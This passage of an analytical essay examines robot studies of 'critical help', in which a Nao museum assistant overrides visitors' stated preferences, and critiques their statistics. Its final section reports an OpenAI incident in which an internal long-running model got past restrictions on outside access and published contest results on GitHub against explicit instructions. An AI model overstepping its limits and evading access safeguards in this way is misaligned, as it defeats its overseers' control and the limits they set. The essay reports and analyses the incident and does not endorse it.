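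Some of the later work uses "autonomy" for the ability to depart from a request. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, say that autonomy means the possibility of unexpected behaviour, including refusal. Delegation could not determine autonomy in this sense, because Bruno can refuse whether Anna names one seat or allows any transport. Her delegation settles how much he can do before he needs a new agreement with her.

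### Robots that reinterpret a visitor's request

From 2021 on, Filippo Cantucci, a researcher at the same institute, worked with Falcone and Castelfranchi to build the levels of help into robots. A robot that goes beyond a request has to infer what the person wants, and may do so badly. For *Investigating Adjustable Social Autonomy in Human Robot Interaction* (2021), the three researchers therefore simulated a robot that learned how far to trust its own ability to read the user. They wanted to show that this "self-trust" would keep the user's satisfaction high even as the robot's ability gradually declined. This makes the contractor's confidence in itself concrete, though a simulation can't establish how people will respond when a robot overrides them.

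Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, tried this with 26 people, aged between 25 and 75. Nao, a small humanoid robot, played the assistant in a virtual museum. It asked each visitor for a favourite artistic period, the periods of no interest and the level of detail they wanted, and then chose a tour. Its rule worked through these options in order:

1. If the curators rated the visitor's favourite period as highly relevant, the robot chose it, with the requested level of detail if possible and the curators' level otherwise.
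2. If not, it looked for a highly relevant period in the same broad category, such as modern art.
3. If there was none, it looked in a neighbouring category.
4. If that failed too, it picked at random from the periods the visitor had not ruled out.

Eleven visitors got the period they had asked for, which Cantucci and Falcone call literal help, and 15 got a different one, which they call critical help. The visitors then rated their satisfaction with the recommendation from 1 to 5, given the period they had chosen. The average was 4.36 after literal help and 3 after critical help, a statistically significant difference.

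Cantucci and Falcone nevertheless consider critical help promising, because 73.3 per cent of those who received it rated it positively. That figure includes four people who gave the middle rating. Only 7 of the 15, or 47 per cent, gave a 4 or a 5. The other four were dissatisfied, and if the average was exactly 3, all four must have given the lowest possible score:

(4 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 6 × 4 + 1 × 5) / 15 = 3

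An average rating of 3 therefore hides a sharp division between visitors who liked the substitute and a smaller group who disliked it strongly.

The comparison is also weak because the robot assigned each kind of help by a rule rather than at random, so everyone in the critical group had chosen a period that the curators thought less relevant. These visitors may have had more unusual tastes and been harder to please. The robot also weighed the visitors' goals against those it attributed to the curators, without telling the visitors. Cantucci and Falcone assume that the curators also wanted the visitors to be satisfied, but a visitor could reasonably have suspected the robot of promoting the museum's favourites.

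It is also debatable whether the robot departed from what people had delegated. The participants knew that it would choose the most suitable tour for them, so the task could be described as open, with the favourite period as a piece of information. But they had no warning that it might override the period they named. The same kind of uncertainty arises when Anna asks for "the early train" and Bruno treats the request as leaving him a choice. Another report from the same year, Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Collaborative Autonomy*, also describes a pilot with 26 participants and a Nao robot as museum assistant. It appears to be the same pilot, so the report shouldn't count as a replication.

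For the larger experiment in *Redefining User Expectations*, Cantucci, Falcone and Marini recruited 84 visitors at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition hall in Rome. They gave each visitor both literal and critical help, in varied order, which avoided the problem of comparing different groups. For literal help, the robot Nao chose the most important works from the visitor's favourite period. For critical help, it also considered works from other periods and the visitor's tolerance of crowds. The virtual museum imitated crowded rooms by adding background noise to the robot's descriptions and disturbance to the images.

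*Redefining User Expectations* reports these average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Scale | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction with the tour | 1 to 5 | 3.17 (1.00) | 3.52 (1.11) |
| Satisfaction with the robot's choice | 1 to 5 | 3.82 (1.04) | 3.48 (0.94) |
| Surprise | −5 to 5 | 3.25 (0.83) | 3.49 (0.88) |

After critical help, people liked the tour more but were less satisfied with the robot's choice and slightly more surprised. All three differences were statistically significant. Cantucci, Falcone and Marini had expected critical help to improve satisfaction with the robot too. They attribute the drop to the risks of going beyond an explicit request, which can cause misunderstanding and rejection.

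The result fits the idea that a client can welcome an outcome and still object to how the contractor reached it. But visitors rated their satisfaction with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits" they had expressed, so a tour drawn entirely from someone's favourite period would naturally score well, whatever that person thought of robots taking the initiative.

The improvement in the tour is also less clear than the averages suggest. It was significant only among people who received critical help first, although order made no difference according to the article's discussion. Visitors may have tended to prefer whichever tour they saw first, which would increase the apparent benefit of critical help for those who received it first and cancel it for the others. Critical help could still have a real benefit, but a smaller one than appeared in the group that received it first.

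The experimenters had also built the noise into the museum and given the robot a reason to avoid it under critical help. Visitors had told the robot how much crowding they could tolerate, though not as part of the request. The experiment therefore shows that using such information can improve a result, but it is weaker evidence that a robot can discover interests people haven't mentioned. The worst outcome for a visitor was a dull or noisy virtual tour, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an unwanted decision about money, health or private information.

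### An AI model that published its results

The theory of collaborative conflicts assumes that the contractor is trying to help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that is hard to reconcile with this assumption. An internal AI model designed to work on its own for very long periods was taking part in a test based on a public contest. The aim was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the internal model found a way to improve the result significantly.

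OpenAI had told the model to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest instructed participants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past restrictions on outside access and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cited it.

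The model's research may have been exactly what OpenAI wanted, but publishing it doesn't fit any level of help. Overhelp leaves the client's plan unchanged, and OpenAI's plan excluded public posting. Critical help achieves the relevant results by other means, but one of those results was keeping the findings inside the company. Hypercritical help would require the model to be protecting some interest the company had overlooked, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that it was. It is as if Anna told Bruno not to show her itinerary to anyone else, and he published it because the booking site asked customers to share their trips.

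This doesn't mean that the model had a private interest. OpenAI describes a system that kept working towards an objective where earlier models would have given up. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though it doesn't say that this caused the publication. The model may have lost track of the restriction, or given the contest's rules more weight than OpenAI's. Falcone and Castelfranchi's analysis of conflicts excludes both misunderstanding and self-interest, so if the model had lost track of the restriction, the incident would fall outside that analysis even without a selfish motive.

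The question of entitlement has a clearer answer because it doesn't depend on the model's motive. OpenAI had not committed to letting the model publish unopposed. It had explicitly limited where the model could post, and the restrictions on outside access were further evidence of what it wanted. The contest's instructions could explain how to enter, but they couldn't override OpenAI's limits. The model would have exceeded its discretion even if it had published the result in a sincere attempt to help.

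After this and similar incidents, OpenAI reacted much like a client facing a crisis of trust in the 2001 account. It paused internal access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the work throughout. The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.
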